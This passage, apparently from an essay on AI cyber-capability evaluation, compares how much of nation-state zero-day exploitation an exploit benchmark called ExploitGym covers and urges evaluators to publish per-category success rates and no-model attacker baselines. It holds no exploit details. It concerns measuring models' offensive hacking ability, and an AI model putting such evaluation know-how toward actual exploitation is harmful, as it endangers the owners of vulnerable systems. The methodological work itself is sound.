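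| Period | CVE numbers from 2021 to 2025 | 2025 |
| Unit | 15 CVEs | 15 CVEs, including "likely" attributions |
| Uncovered share | 67%, counting only V8 as covered | At least about 50%, for appliances |
| Result | 6.8% to 73.5% | 8.7% to 58.7%, if the other half counts as covered |

The second column overstates ExploitGym's coverage, because the other half of the states' zero-days includes flaws in business servers and Windows programs that the benchmark lacks. An evaluator with the full list of zero-days could calculate the actual share that ExploitGym doesn't cover, which would widen the range.

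Evaluators should also publish success rates for each category, as OpenAI does for the runtimes, parsers and proxies in Sandbox Bench. Others can then calculate a score for attackers the evaluator didn't consider. Evaluators who claim uplift should also report how many of the same bugs the attacker could exploit without the model.
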